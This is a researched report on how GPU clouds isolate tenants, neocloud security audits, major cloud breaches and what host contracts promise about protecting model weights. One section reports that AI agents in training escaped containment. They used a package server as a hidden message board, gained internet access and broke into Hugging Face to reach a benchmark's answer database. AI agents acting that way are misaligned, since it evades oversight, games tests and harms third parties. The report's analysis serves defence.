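Enclaves are meant to keep a host's own staff away from the weights. Every host with more than one customer also has a more basic duty to isolate customers from each other. This takes ordinary software and careful settings rather than special chips, but tests in 2025 and 2026 found that many neoclouds did it badly.

### How a GPU cloud separates its tenants

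Tenants of the same cloud may share servers, networks, storage or the provider's management software. The provider needs a barrier at each of these points, and ideally a second one in case the first fails.

| What tenants share | Usual barrier | What can happen if it is missing or wrongly set |
|---|---|---|
| A server | A virtual machine for each tenant, or only one tenant per server | A tenant that breaks out of its container can reach its neighbors' files |
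| The cluster scheduler | A separate Kubernetes cluster for each tenant | Tenants see one another's projects, and an intruder can move between them |
| The ordinary network | Virtual networks, which switches or network cards enforce | One tenant's servers can connect to another's |
| The InfiniBand network between GPU servers | Partition keys and management keys | A tenant can list other tenants' machines or, at worst, reconfigure the network |
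| Storage | Separate networks and permissions | A tenant can see or open another's files |
| The management network | No access for any tenant | A tenant can reach the controllers that restart and reinstall servers |
| Monitoring screens | A separate login to the underlying data for each tenant | A tenant can watch what the others are running |
| A server that changes hands | A full wipe, including firmware and network cards | Old data or altered software passes to the next tenant |

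Containers are the weakest barrier in common use. All the containers on a server run on one operating system, so a program that breaks out of its container can take over the whole server. With virtual machines, an attacker must also get past the hypervisor to reach another tenant. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) advises against separating tenants on one server with containers alone, because a hacker who escaped could look at another tenant's model weights.

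CoreWeave itself once used a weaker design. On its early service, several tenants shared one Kubernetes cluster, separated only by "namespaces", which are labeled sections of the cluster. Patel and colleagues call that service insecure and say CoreWeave had moved to one cluster per tenant a couple of years before they wrote.

On an ordinary Ethernet network, the provider puts tenants on separate virtual networks. Either the switches or network cards such as NVIDIA's BlueField can enforce the separation. In early 2025, Patel and colleagues saw only the most advanced operators using the cards this way, and named CoreWeave, Oracle, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The cards can enforce the separation only if the provider has locked tenants out of them, and BlueField's default mode does not do this on bare-metal servers.

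### Why InfiniBand is hard to secure

Many GPU clusters link their servers with InfiniBand, a very fast kind of network that NVIDIA sells. Its designers intended it for supercomputers, whose users share the machine but generally do not attack one another. A controller called the subnet manager configures the whole network and sends its instructions over the same cables that carry users' data.

Each packet on the network carries a partition key, a number that identifies the group of machines it belongs to. Switches drop packets whose key does not match. Every machine also belongs to a default partition so that the subnet manager can reach it. If tenants are full members of the default partition, they can all reach one another through it, even if the operator has also put them in separate partitions.

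Oracle describes the work it took to close such gaps when it began offering InfiniBand to customers who fully control their servers. It makes customers' machines "limited" members of the default partition, which can communicate with the subnet manager but not with each other. Its engineers also found that these customers can change the hardware number that determines which partition a machine joins, so Oracle records these numbers at the factory, and the network shuts off any connection where the wrong one appears. Each device has its own management key, which changes daily, and a lock on the network card stops a customer's server from posing as the subnet manager.

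Oracle wrote this account of its own defenses, so it does not prove that they work at every site, but it shows why a smaller company might make mistakes in securing InfiniBand. Oracle found so little public guidance that it worked with its hardware vendor on undocumented details and joined the industry's trade association to read the specifications.

NVIDIA acknowledges that customers underuse InfiniBand's security features and that a small mistake in tenant isolation can expose proprietary data. It now offers preset security profiles that an operator can apply in minutes, and a tool that checks the settings and suggests fixes. The presets should prevent many mistakes on new clusters, but an operator still has to choose the right one. The middle profile turns on partition keys, but only the strictest adds the full set of management keys.

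### NVIDIAScape and the 2025 ratings

SemiAnalysis began rating GPU clouds in March 2025 under the name ClusterMAX. The second edition, in November 2025, rated 84 providers. Only CoreWeave received the top grade, Platinum. Nebius, Oracle, Microsoft's Azure, Crusoe and Fluidstack received Gold. Google, Amazon, Together AI and Lambda were among those rated Silver.

A high grade from SemiAnalysis does not guarantee that a provider is secure, because security is one of ten criteria, along with others such as price and network speed. SemiAnalysis also grades providers relative to their competitors, so a provider can rank near the top despite a weakness that most of the industry shares.

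NVIDIAScape was a widespread flaw in the software that connects containers to NVIDIA's GPUs. The security company Wiz reported it to NVIDIA in May 2025, and NVIDIA published a fix on July 15. A helper program with full control of the server accepted settings from the customer's container, so a malicious customer could make it run their own code. In *NVIDIAScape*, Wiz warns that the customer could then steal or alter the models of every other customer on the same machine. The flaw's severity score was 9.0 out of 10, and the attack needed only a three-line file. Wiz recommends putting at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, around each customer's containers.

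SemiAnalysis then tested the clusters it was rating and could still exploit the flaw at more than a dozen providers. Testing ended in mid-September, two months after the fix came out. The providers also had unusual warning, because SemiAnalysis had sent them its criteria on August 6, and some had hurried to patch critical flaws they learned about only from this contact.

Fluidstack, which builds sites for the frontier AI developer Anthropic, was one of the vulnerable providers. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Fluidstack* that the company fixed the flaw on their first test cluster within minutes of hearing about it. The same flaw then turned up on a second test setup, where Fluidstack arranged a maintenance window and fixed it in under an hour. The company was not yet in NVIDIA's embargo program but was taking steps to join.

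That response was impressive, but a thief would not have told Fluidstack about the flaw. The episode shows a gap in Fluidstack's patching process in 2025, shortly before Anthropic announced its $50 billion project. It does not show a flaw in Anthropic's own sites, because the test clusters were not Anthropic's.

### The tests of April to July 2026

In its next round, between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters at 25 providers in depth and gave many smaller services a lighter check. Earlier rounds had mostly checked whether software was up to date, but this one grew into full security audits. Nanos and colleagues used only already public flaws, some more than three years old, and discovered no new ones. They relied on their experience with these systems and on help from AI models.

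The testers could see information about other tenants through open management networks, ordinary networks that weren't divided between tenants, and badly configured InfiniBand, storage and monitoring screens. They also broke out of containers and virtual machines on shared servers. The exposed customers included banks, telephone companies, universities, AI labs and the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the world's ten largest economies. The intelligence agency's provider fixed the flaw within a week, and the testers confirmed the fix.

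#### One login for every tenant's records

Testers found the intelligence agency's records through a provider's monitoring system. Its screen at first showed them another tenant's machine next to their own. After reporting this, they found that the screen used a single key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements, so the provider had separated its customers only in what the screen displayed.

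The records showed the names of each tenant's projects, how busy its GPUs were, how full its folders were and how many requests its models were answering. Nanos and colleagues do not report seeing the agency's files or any model's weights. Still, a rival could learn a lot about an AI developer's plans from such records, and a thief could use them to choose a target.

#### A takeover from one account to another

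The most serious case involved vCluster, software that gives each tenant its own Kubernetes controls. The provider ran it in a mode where tenants still share servers, against the supplier's advice. Software across the cluster was more than two years out of date. The rule meant to block traffic between tenants did not work properly, and the program that manages containers on each server was reachable from the public internet.

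Each mistake made the others worse. Nanos and colleagues identified three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run programs on its machines, and built one of these attacks in an afternoon. To avoid harming a real customer, they had the provider set up a second account for them and used their first account to take it over.

One real tenant on the same cluster sold access to open AI models. An attacker could have read its users' prompts and perhaps changed the models' answers. Nanos and colleagues point out that many people now let AI agents automatically run the commands in an answer, so a changed answer could give an attacker control of a user's computer.

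#### InfiniBand and old software

At one provider, the testers' cluster had its own partition but could still reach the default one. A standard diagnostic command listed 532 hostnames and endpoints, including those of other customers, and the testers did not probe further. At another provider, they could see 80 machines on the network but could not connect their own four to each other. That provider also had not set the management key, and said it had skipped the step in its rush to hand over the machines.

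At least one of these two cases seems to predate the 2026 round. Nanos and colleagues say that a provider's marketing team asked them twice to remove or soften a sentence about visible endpoints because it could hurt the brand. The researchers refused, but corrected the date of the test to November 2025. The provider said its engineers had fixed the keys by the end of that year.

NVIDIAScape also still worked at several providers a year after NVIDIA's fix. The testers escaped their containers and took control of the virtual machines underneath, but did not try to go further. The virtual machines are the kind of second barrier that Wiz recommends between one customer's container and other customers.

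### How much weight the results can bear

The 2026 findings are individual cases, so they do not show what share of neoclouds a buyer should avoid. The testers also worked on clusters that the providers had lent them for a rating. A provider that knows an inspection is coming will probably fix some problems first, so ordinary customers may get less secure clusters than the testers did. But the provider that blamed its missing key on haste may have finished clusters that are more secure than the one it lent.

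SemiAnalysis sells research on this industry and gains attention from a dramatic article. However, vCluster, which supplied the software in the takeover case, supports SemiAnalysis's account. In *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), vCluster repeats the list of mistakes and says it helped the provider move to a safer design before publication. It blames the provider's configuration and recommends its own mode with separate servers for each tenant. That recommendation suits its business, but its documentation had already given the same advice.

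vCluster also argues that separate servers are not enough if the network between them is open, and that any barrier can fail through misconfiguration. Buyers therefore need to know how a provider checks its settings as well as which technology it has bought.

A customer independently reached a similar view of the industry. In November 2026, Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, wrote on X that some "top" neoclouds he had spoken to "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms or physical datacenter security practices". *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that Wendell trusted only one of the providers he evaluated to handle customers' work. Prior takes that provider to be Nebius, which had told shareholders that Databricks chose its cloud. Wendell's post is weaker evidence than a test, because he gave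 no details that an outsider could check. But his company was looking to buy computing and had no obvious reason to criticize potential suppliers.

### Providers' answers and the missing names

Nanos and colleagues told every provider what they had found and gave them 90 days to make repairs. All of them met the deadline. The testers either confirmed each repair themselves or received written assurance of it from the provider. When a provider was slow, silent or hostile, the testers warned its customers and investors, which proved effective.

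Ninety days is a normal limit in security research, but a long time for a customer whose data is exposed. In the takeover case, the testers had to follow up repeatedly over a few months. The written confirmations are also less reliable than the repairs the testers checked, particularly when they come from companies that had not noticed software two years out of date.

Most of the vulnerable providers remain anonymous, but *Radiant/Ori*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, names two from the previous round. It reports that Ori and FPT had misconfigured the InfiniBand partition key and the key that protects the network's records. Among larger companies, the 2026 article names Azure, whose GPU driver was older than the recommended minimum in one of the environments tested. Azure passed four other version checks, while an unnamed Bronze provider failed all four.

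Anonymity gave providers a reason to cooperate and protected their customers while repairs were under way. However, a developer cannot tell from the published results whether a particular host was affected, so it has to ask each host for its own findings and proof of the repairs.

Neoclouds have published little about how they isolate customers. CoreWeave's marketing material makes the most specific claims. Its *Products & Services* promises that every server in its Kubernetes service has only one tenant, and its *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating* cites the company's penetration tests (attempts by hired hackers to break in) and membership of embargo programs. Single-tenant servers remove the danger of another customer on the same server escaping from a container, but they don't establish whether shared storage or monitoring is isolated. Nebius told its shareholders that Databricks'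 choice "demonstrates our ability to support demanding AI R&D workloads", which is a claim about performance more than isolation.

### Rewards for finding flaws

A company can also run a bug bounty program, paying outside researchers who report flaws privately and promising not to sue them for looking. Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the most serious flaws in their clouds. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud with a paid program, Together AI, while the others offered at most an address for reports.

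Researchers who report a serious flaw to a neocloud provider are usually paid nothing. A routine check of versions and settings would have caught most of the problems of 2026 without a bug bounty, though. Bounties would most help providers that already patch promptly.

Pressure from testers has led to some improvement. SemiAnalysis reports that after its 2025 feedback, the cloud company Vultr joined NVIDIA's embargo program and contacted AMD, which then set up a similar program. These programs warn members about flaws before they become public, but the benefit depends on how quickly members act. A provider that patches once a month could still leave its customers exposed after a flaw becomes public.

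AI makes such delays more dangerous because it helps attackers turn the public description of a flaw into a working attack. Nanos and colleagues built their own demonstrations partly with freely downloadable Chinese models, after the leading American models refused to help. They found no clear change in the number of newly published flaws in basic software such as Kubernetes and Docker, though they had expected AI to cause a surge.

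### What this means for frontier developers

Frontier developers avoid the worst of these problems by renting whole clusters, usually on bare metal, so no other customer's containers run on their servers and they don't need to share a Kubernetes cluster. Nanos and colleagues list unnamed AI labs among the exposed customers, but they do not report reaching a frontier model's weights. Their results are therefore better evidence about the neoclouds' competence than about how easily someone could steal Claude or ChatGPT today.

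Tenants with separate racks can still share InfiniBand switches, a storage system or a management network. Oracle takes precautions because its bare-metal customers share infrastructure in this way. If the operator has misconfigured the network partitions, another tenant may be able to find the developer's machines and try to connect to them. Having only one tenant in a building removes this danger, provided that the building's networks are not connected to the provider's other sites.

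The provider's own systems are a bigger concern. An attacker could open a small account, break out of it, and look for the passwords or keys that the provider's engineers use across the company. If several customers' servers shared a master key like the one Nanos and colleagues found at one neocloud, a flaw in the provider's cheapest shared service could let the attacker into its most valuable dedicated cluster. A developer should therefore ask whether its machines have their own keys and management network, even when the contract promises exclusive use of the hardware.

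Slow patching affects dedicated clusters too, because the provider is usually still responsible for updating their firmware. A provider that leaves a container tool unpatched for a year may do the same with the firmware on its management controllers.

The risk is also higher for work outside the main clusters. Developers buy some capacity at short notice, and a researcher might copy a model to a smaller rented service for a quick experiment. If that service isolates its tenants poorly, the security of the main cluster does not protect the copy.

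On RAND's scale, a host with these flaws would struggle to meet even SL2, the level meant to stop professional hackers looking for easy opportunities. Public flaws with known fixes are among the easiest. A developer can make its own systems more secure than its host's by adding encryption and controls, but it then has to treat the network around its servers as hostile.

### When the tenant's own model attacks

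Isolation also has to contain the developer's own models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system carried out the whole intrusion. Five days later, OpenAI identified the attackers as its own models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

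According to Nanos and colleagues, the trouble had begun inside OpenAI in May, when an agent without internet access attacked the internal server that supplied it with software packages. Later agents found files it had left there and began using the server as a message board. They gained internet access on May 26. OpenAI discovered the activity on July 4, patched the server and cleared the messages, but by July 8 the agents had found another way to leave messages.

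The attack on Hugging Face started the next day. The agents targeted the database that held the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. By July 11 they had administrator control of several of Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters, which had no rule to reject containers that requested excessive privileges. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on July 13. It found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no sign that they had tampered with public models.

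OpenAI noticed its agents' latest break-in on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had contained its side of the attack. A cloud provider therefore cannot count on a developer to notice quickly when a model escapes its test environment.

In this account, the agents moved through OpenAI's research systems and then Hugging Face's, but did not attack the cloud company whose machines they ran on. However, an agent that takes control of a rented bare-metal server starts from the same position as a hostile tenant. It can probe the network card, the InfiniBand network and any management connection the provider has left open. If a rival developer rents a neighboring cluster, the security of that developer's weights depends on the same barriers that failed in the neocloud tests.

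## What breaches at the largest cloud companies show

The neoclouds that did badly in SemiAnalysis's tests are young companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have run clouds for longer, employ far larger security teams, and host much of the computing behind Claude and ChatGPT. Their best-known breaches involved email, databases and login systems rather than AI clusters. These breaches are still relevant to the security of model weights, because the developer's staff and the provider's engineers reach a cluster through accounts, and someone who can forge or steal an account may not need to attack the cluster.

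### How Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key

In May 2023, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government began reading email on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a US panel of government and private-sector experts, interviewed 20 organizations, including Microsoft.

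The hackers had stolen a signing key. When someone signs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token, a digital pass that the person's software shows to other services. The provider signs the token with a secret key, and the other services accept any token with a valid signature. Anyone who has the key can make a token in someone else's name without knowing that person's password.

Microsoft created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed doing so. Staff had been replacing consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after a major outage linked to the process. It had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams how old the active keys were.

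A consumer key should not have given access to business or government mailboxes. But Microsoft had begun listing its consumer and business keys in one place, at customers' request, without properly updating its token-checking software to tell the two kinds of key apart. Business email therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, which gave the hackers access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

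The attackers used this access selectively, entering the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department was the first to notice the breach, on June 15, when its security analysts saw unusual access to its mail systems. The next day they received alerts from a rule they had written, named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule had raised false alarms before, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft. The rule depended on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium license, which few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and didn't discover until June 26 that someone was forging tokens with Microsoft's key.

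Other victims had trouble finding out what had happened to them. The Commerce Department did not have the premium license, so Microsoft had never collected detailed records of its earlier mailbox activity. Some people ignored Microsoft's warnings, thinking they might be spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email telling him to change his password might be a fraud, and learned from the FBI a month later that hackers had been in his account.

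### What Microsoft could not explain

When the board finished its review, nine months after the intrusion, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who stole the key at its creation to an attacker with a quantum computer.

An earlier intrusion may explain the later one. In 2021, Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's corporate network through the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had just bought, and looked for documents about Azure's management and login systems. Microsoft believes the two intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence.

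On September 6, 2023, Microsoft announced that the key had most probably leaked through a crash dump. It soon realized that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the board so in November but did not correct the public statement until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft had considered the errors "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause could not properly judge the risk of staying on its cloud. The board also could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys.

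The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and "should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other providers already used protections that Microsoft lacked, which supports this conclusion. Google records many of the tokens it issues so it can recognize forgeries. Amazon's system signs each request with a signature that works only for that action, and Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys. However, the board learned about these protections mainly from the providers and did not investigate a breach at any of them, so its findings are much weaker evidence about their security than about Microsoft's.

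### A flaw that opened other customers' accounts

Two years later, a researcher found a way to impersonate Microsoft's customers without stealing a key. The flaw was in Entra ID, which manages logins for organizations on Microsoft's cloud. According to *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the researcher's account, Microsoft's services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act on a user's behalf when communicating with one another. An old programming interface accepted these tokens without checking which customer they came from. The researcher could request a token in a test account, change the customer number in the accompanying message, and pose as a user of another organization.

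The attacker needed only an organization's customer number, which is public, and the identifying number of one of its users. Microsoft assigned user numbers in sequence, so guessing one would have taken minutes to hours. The attacker could then find and impersonate a Global Admin, who can take control of everything the organization runs on Azure.

Customers could do little to prevent or detect this. The tokens bypassed their sign-in rules, Microsoft kept no log of issuing them, and the old interface did not log what someone read with them. Changes to an account would usually be logged, but they would be attributed to the real administrator, not the attacker.

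Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide on July 17, 2025, three days after the researcher reported it, and found no abuse in its internal records. Those records may be more detailed than the ones customers can see, but because of the missing logs, this finding is less reassuring than it would be for a well-monitored system.

Entra was in the news again in November 2026 because hackers had obtained information about customers' accounts, including administrators' email addresses (Okunytė, 2026, *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data*). This is much less serious than control of an account, but an attacker can use the information to choose whose password to steal.

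### Old accounts and old servers

A Russian intelligence group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard broke into the company by trying a few likely passwords on many accounts, a method called password spraying, until one worked on an old test account, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*. Microsoft detected the attack on January 12, 2024. By then the group had reached some of the company's most sensitive corporate email.

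The stolen emails contained passwords, keys or other secrets, which the hackers then tried elsewhere. In March, Microsoft disclosed that the hackers had reached some of its source code and internal systems. *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces the company's statement that it had found no evidence that customer-facing systems were compromised. The intrusion did more damage after Microsoft discovered it because the hackers already had the emails.

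Oracle's breach in 2025 also started in old systems. In March, a hacker called "rose87168" offered to sell data linked to more than 140,000 Oracle Cloud customers, including encrypted login details. Oracle replied that there had been "no breach of Oracle Cloud" and that no customers had lost data. Several customers then confirmed that the hacker's samples included their data, according to SecurityWeek's *Oracle Confirms Cloud Hack*. An unnamed source told the security firm CyberAngel that an attacker had access to Oracle's shared login service as early as January through a 2020 Java flaw, and that Oracle learned of a possible breach in late February.

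Oracle told affected customers privately, at first reportedly only by word of mouth. It began sending written notices on April 7, more than two weeks after the news broke, according to SecurityWeek. In them, Oracle acknowledged that a hacker had taken user names from two "obsolete" servers, but denied that the servers had ever been part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its current cloud. Computing's *Oracle still denying confirmed data breach* explains that the denial was technically true because the servers belonged to an older service, Oracle Cloud Classic.

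Oracle's description of the data as old is harder to accept. It told customers that the system had been out of use for eight years, but Bloomberg found that some of the stolen logins dated from 2024, according to *Oracle tells clients of second recent hack, log-in data stolen* (Singh, 2025). A customer that relied on Oracle's first statement would have had no reason to change its passwords. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), said the breach's scope was unconfirmed but warned that logins written into scripts or other software are hard to find and can give an attacker long-term access.

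### Keys to other customers' databases

Wiz, which reported NVIDIAScape, has twice found ways to access other customers' databases in Cosmos DB, a Microsoft service. In 2021 it exploited flaws in a feature for displaying data and obtained the keys to other customers' accounts. Wiz's *ChaosDB* says the flaws let any user read, change or delete a large number of commercial databases. Security Affairs' *ChaosDB, a Critical Cosmos DB flaw affected thousands of Microsoft Azure Customers* reports that Microsoft told customers it had no sign that anyone but the researcher had obtained their keys, and that accounts behind a firewall had extra protection.

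The flaw that Wiz disclosed on July 30, 2026, and described in *CosmosEscape*, was more serious. A specially written database query let Wiz's researchers run their own commands on a Microsoft server that handled many customers' requests. There they found credentials leading to a master key that could retrieve the key to every Cosmos DB account, in every region. They could also reach a directory of accounts, which an attacker could search for a particular company. Accounts that customers had cut off from the public internet were also exposed, because the compromised server enforced that isolation.

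Wiz belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Microsoft's rival Google (Claims Journal, *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure*, 2026). Wiz therefore has a commercial interest in publicizing Microsoft's flaws, but Microsoft confirmed this one. Microsoft blocked the attack path within 48 hours of Wiz's report in November 2025 and took until July 2026 to remove the master key across its regions.

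Customers learned of the flaw eight months after Microsoft did. The delay was reasonable because publishing earlier could have helped attackers while the master key still existed, but customers could not take the risk into account in the meantime. Microsoft found no unauthorized access in its logs. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *One Key, Every Database* notes that Microsoft has not disclosed when the flaw first appeared, so outsiders do not know how far back it would have had to check.

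### Customers' own mistakes

The provider was at fault in all these cases, but the American bank Capital One could have prevented its 2019 breach by itself. A former Amazon engineer copied data on about 106 million people from the bank's storage on AWS. Capital One had misconfigured a firewall, which let her obtain the firewall's temporary login details, and had given the firewall permission to read far more data than it needed. Her requests for the files therefore appeared to be authorized. Amazon later added a protection against the technique she had used, so a provider can sometimes make customers' mistakes less dangerous.

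*Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes attacks in which hackers used AI agents and compromised service principals (the accounts that programs use to log in) to explore Azure, delete resources and look for more credentials. An attacker who controls such an account doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the cloud itself.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell who was at fault. In August 2026, a hacker claimed to have stolen millions of records from the Azure accounts of McDonald's, Vodafone and other large companies (Arghire, 2026, *Fortune 500 Companies Hit in Azure Data Theft Campaign*). Nobody had confirmed a breach when Abdullahi (2026) wrote *3.6M Azure Records Allegedly Stolen From Major Companies*. The claim is therefore not evidence of a failure at Microsoft. Even if the records are real, the hacker may have got them with passwords stolen from customers.

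An AI developer can prevent a breach like Capital One's with careful settings and narrow permissions. Careful settings would not have stopped the Entra or CosmosEscape attacks, so the developer also has to plan for failures in the provider's own systems.

### Whether the same failures could reach model weights

The table groups the cases by what failed and gives the most plausible route to model weights on a cluster reserved for one developer. These routes are inferences, because none of the attackers or researchers is known to have tried them.

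| Case | What failed | Who found it | Possible route to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Identity system, old key, disclosure | A customer | Forged logins, if the developer's storage or server controls accepted them |
| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | Identity system, tenant separation | Outside researcher | Administrator rights over the developer's Azure account |
| Midnight Blizzard, 2024 | Old test account | Microsoft | Passwords or keys in stolen email |
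| Oracle, 2025 | Old servers, disclosure | Oracle, reportedly | Reused passwords |
| ChaosDB, 2021, and CosmosEscape, 2026 | Tenant separation | Wiz | Indirect, through services that keep their data in Cosmos DB |
| Capital One, 2019 | Customer's settings | Outside tip | Excessive permissions on the developer's own storage |

The Entra flaw offers the clearest route to stealing model weights. An attacker posing as an administrator could have changed who was allowed to read a developer's storage on Azure, even if the developer had exclusive use of its chips. The attacker might then have copied the weights to another Azure account without the traffic passing through the developer's own network monitors. A developer with its own cluster at a neocloud or a leased site could also have been exposed if its staff signed in to that cluster through Entra.

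It is less certain that the Storm-0558 hackers could have reached storage or servers. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key they stole could have given access to other Microsoft and outside applications that trusted its signature, but did not establish whether these included the controls for either. Microsoft is confident that the hackers used the key only for email.

The database flaws would probably not have exposed weights directly, since developers normally keep such large files in other kinds of storage. But Entra ID keeps data in Cosmos DB, and Wiz warned that an attacker might have been able to move from the database to services built on it, though it did not demonstrate this.

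Encryption would block several of these routes if the developer ran the key service itself and released keys only after remote attestation, because a forged login alone would not let an attacker read the stored files.

The State Department's experience also suggests that a developer should write its own alerts. A cluster that serves a model does much the same work every day, so a program that suddenly reads all the weights should be easier to notice than an intruder reading email. These alerts require logs from the host, which the developer should arrange to receive in advance. The board recommended that cloud providers give customers a record of all access to their business data, including access by the provider, at no extra charge.

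These cases are no guide to physical security, because none of the intruders is known to have entered a data center.

### How much the record proves

On a pessimistic reading, even the best-funded hosts cannot keep out determined states, and they may be slow to tell their customers. Chinese and Russian groups both broke into Microsoft within about a year. Microsoft failed to notice the theft of a signing key, one of the most sensitive secrets a cloud company has, and left its wrong explanation of the theft uncorrected for six months. Oracle publicly denied a breach while privately confirming it to customers. A developer cannot safely assume that a large cloud company would stop the same groups from stealing model weights, or would promptly tell the developer if they succeeded.

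These breaches can be read more favorably, because the largest cloud companies are attacked often and outsiders know a lot about their failures. A government board questioned Microsoft for months, and Wiz and other researchers search the big clouds for flaws. Few neoclouds or AI companies have faced comparable scrutiny. The large providers can also respond quickly, as Microsoft did with the Entra and Cosmos DB flaws, and they can learn from a breach, as Google did when it rebuilt its login system after Chinese hackers broke into the company in 2009. Joyce (2024), who served on the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to replace outdated technology and improve its security. The Entra and CosmosEscape flaws came to light after he wrote this, so the work was far from finished.

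A young AI company that left the cloud would have to build its own login systems, logs and response teams. OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that such a company might not do better than the large cloud companies.

The record supports the pessimistic view that a hyperscaler cannot reliably stop a state. It does not show that a developer would be safer elsewhere. Nobody outside these companies can calculate how often their security fails, because they do not publish the number of serious attacks on each provider, the share that succeeded, or the number of systems exposed. The board also noted that providers do not always register a flaw in the public CVE list if they can fix it without the customer's help. Expert Insights' *Cosmos DB Flaw Put Every Database On The Service At Risk* reports that CosmosEscape received no CVE number. Microsoft's prominence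 among these cases may therefore reflect closer scrutiny as well as weaker security, and a count of known breaches cannot be used to rank the hyperscalers.

As of early December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights from a company hosting them. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND cites began with people who had received the models legitimately. The lack of confirmed thefts is some evidence that criminals are not regularly stealing weights from data centers, because they would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, as the Oracle hacker did. It is much weaker evidence that states are not stealing them, because states have strong reason to keep a theft secret and could run the stolen model on their own machines.

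## What contracts promise about security

If thieves copied a model's weights from a host's machines, the host's contract with the developer would determine how soon it had to tell the developer and how much it had to pay. Most of these contracts are private. When Anthropic signed with CoreWeave in April 2026, the two companies declined to disclose precise financial terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave's AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). But US securities rules sometimes require a supplier to publish a large contract. CoreWeave's filings include its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, and its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from December 2023.

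### CoreWeave's agreements with OpenAI and Meta

CoreWeave removed many numbers from the public copies and published only the titles of the exhibits that set out its detailed security standards. Outsiders can therefore see most of the duties but often cannot tell how strict they are.

| Subject | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, 2023 | Missing from the public copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's access to customer data | Only to obey a legal demand | Also as needed to provide the service | Nothing |
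| Security standards | At least as strict as CoreWeave's own, and no weaker than the industry's | Industry practice, including encryption in storage and transit | The detailed standards |
| Subcontractors | OpenAI approves those doing important work, except CoreWeave's affiliates | Meta approves all of them | Names of those OpenAI approved |
| Notice of a breach | "Without undue delay" | "Immediately" | The deadlines in hours or days |
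| Suspension by CoreWeave | Legal orders, agreed outages, disasters, unpaid bills | Also whenever CoreWeave thinks its own security requires it | How long a bill can go unpaid |
| Deletion | CoreWeave retains nothing | On Meta's request, after a recovery period | Length of the recovery period |
| Liability for security failures | Separate cap | Separate cap | Both amounts |

OpenAI's terms with CoreWeave are mostly stricter than Meta's. That may reflect OpenAI's importance to CoreWeave, but the two agreements also cover different services. OpenAI rents bare-metal servers, while Meta's agreement covers CoreWeave's wider range of cloud services, some of which CoreWeave cannot run without handling the customer's data.

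### Controls and limits on staff

The promise to match industry standards protects a developer only as well as the industry's usual practices do. Most neoclouds in SemiAnalysis's tests were slow to patch, so a host could keep this promise and still be easy to break into. If OpenAI wants anything stricter than the agreed standards, CoreWeave treats the request as a new feature, charges OpenAI the cost plus a margin, and can refuse if the work is technologically or commercially impracticable. A developer trying to reach RAND's higher security levels on these terms would have to pay for most of the improvement itself.

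The agreement's ban on access to OpenAI's data is unusually firm, but it doesn't bar access to the machines. CoreWeave is responsible for "smarthands" support, another name for remote hands, and its staff must have enough skill and experience for their work. The published text does not mention background checks or a second person's approval for risky commands, though the missing exhibit may cover both.

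CoreWeave also agreed to limit what it records about OpenAI's use of the service to measures such as uptime, error rates and how busy the machines are. The Meta agreement lets CoreWeave use its statistics for any internal purpose, as long as they do not identify Meta or reveal Meta's confidential information. A developer whose host builds competing models would want the limits in OpenAI's agreement.

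OpenAI is solely responsible for securing its own software and data on the servers, except where CoreWeave or its subcontractor caused the incident by breaching the security standards. To recover money under this clause after a theft of model weights, OpenAI would have to show which standard CoreWeave broke and that the failure led to the theft, not just that the weights were taken from a CoreWeave building.

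### Subcontractors and new owners

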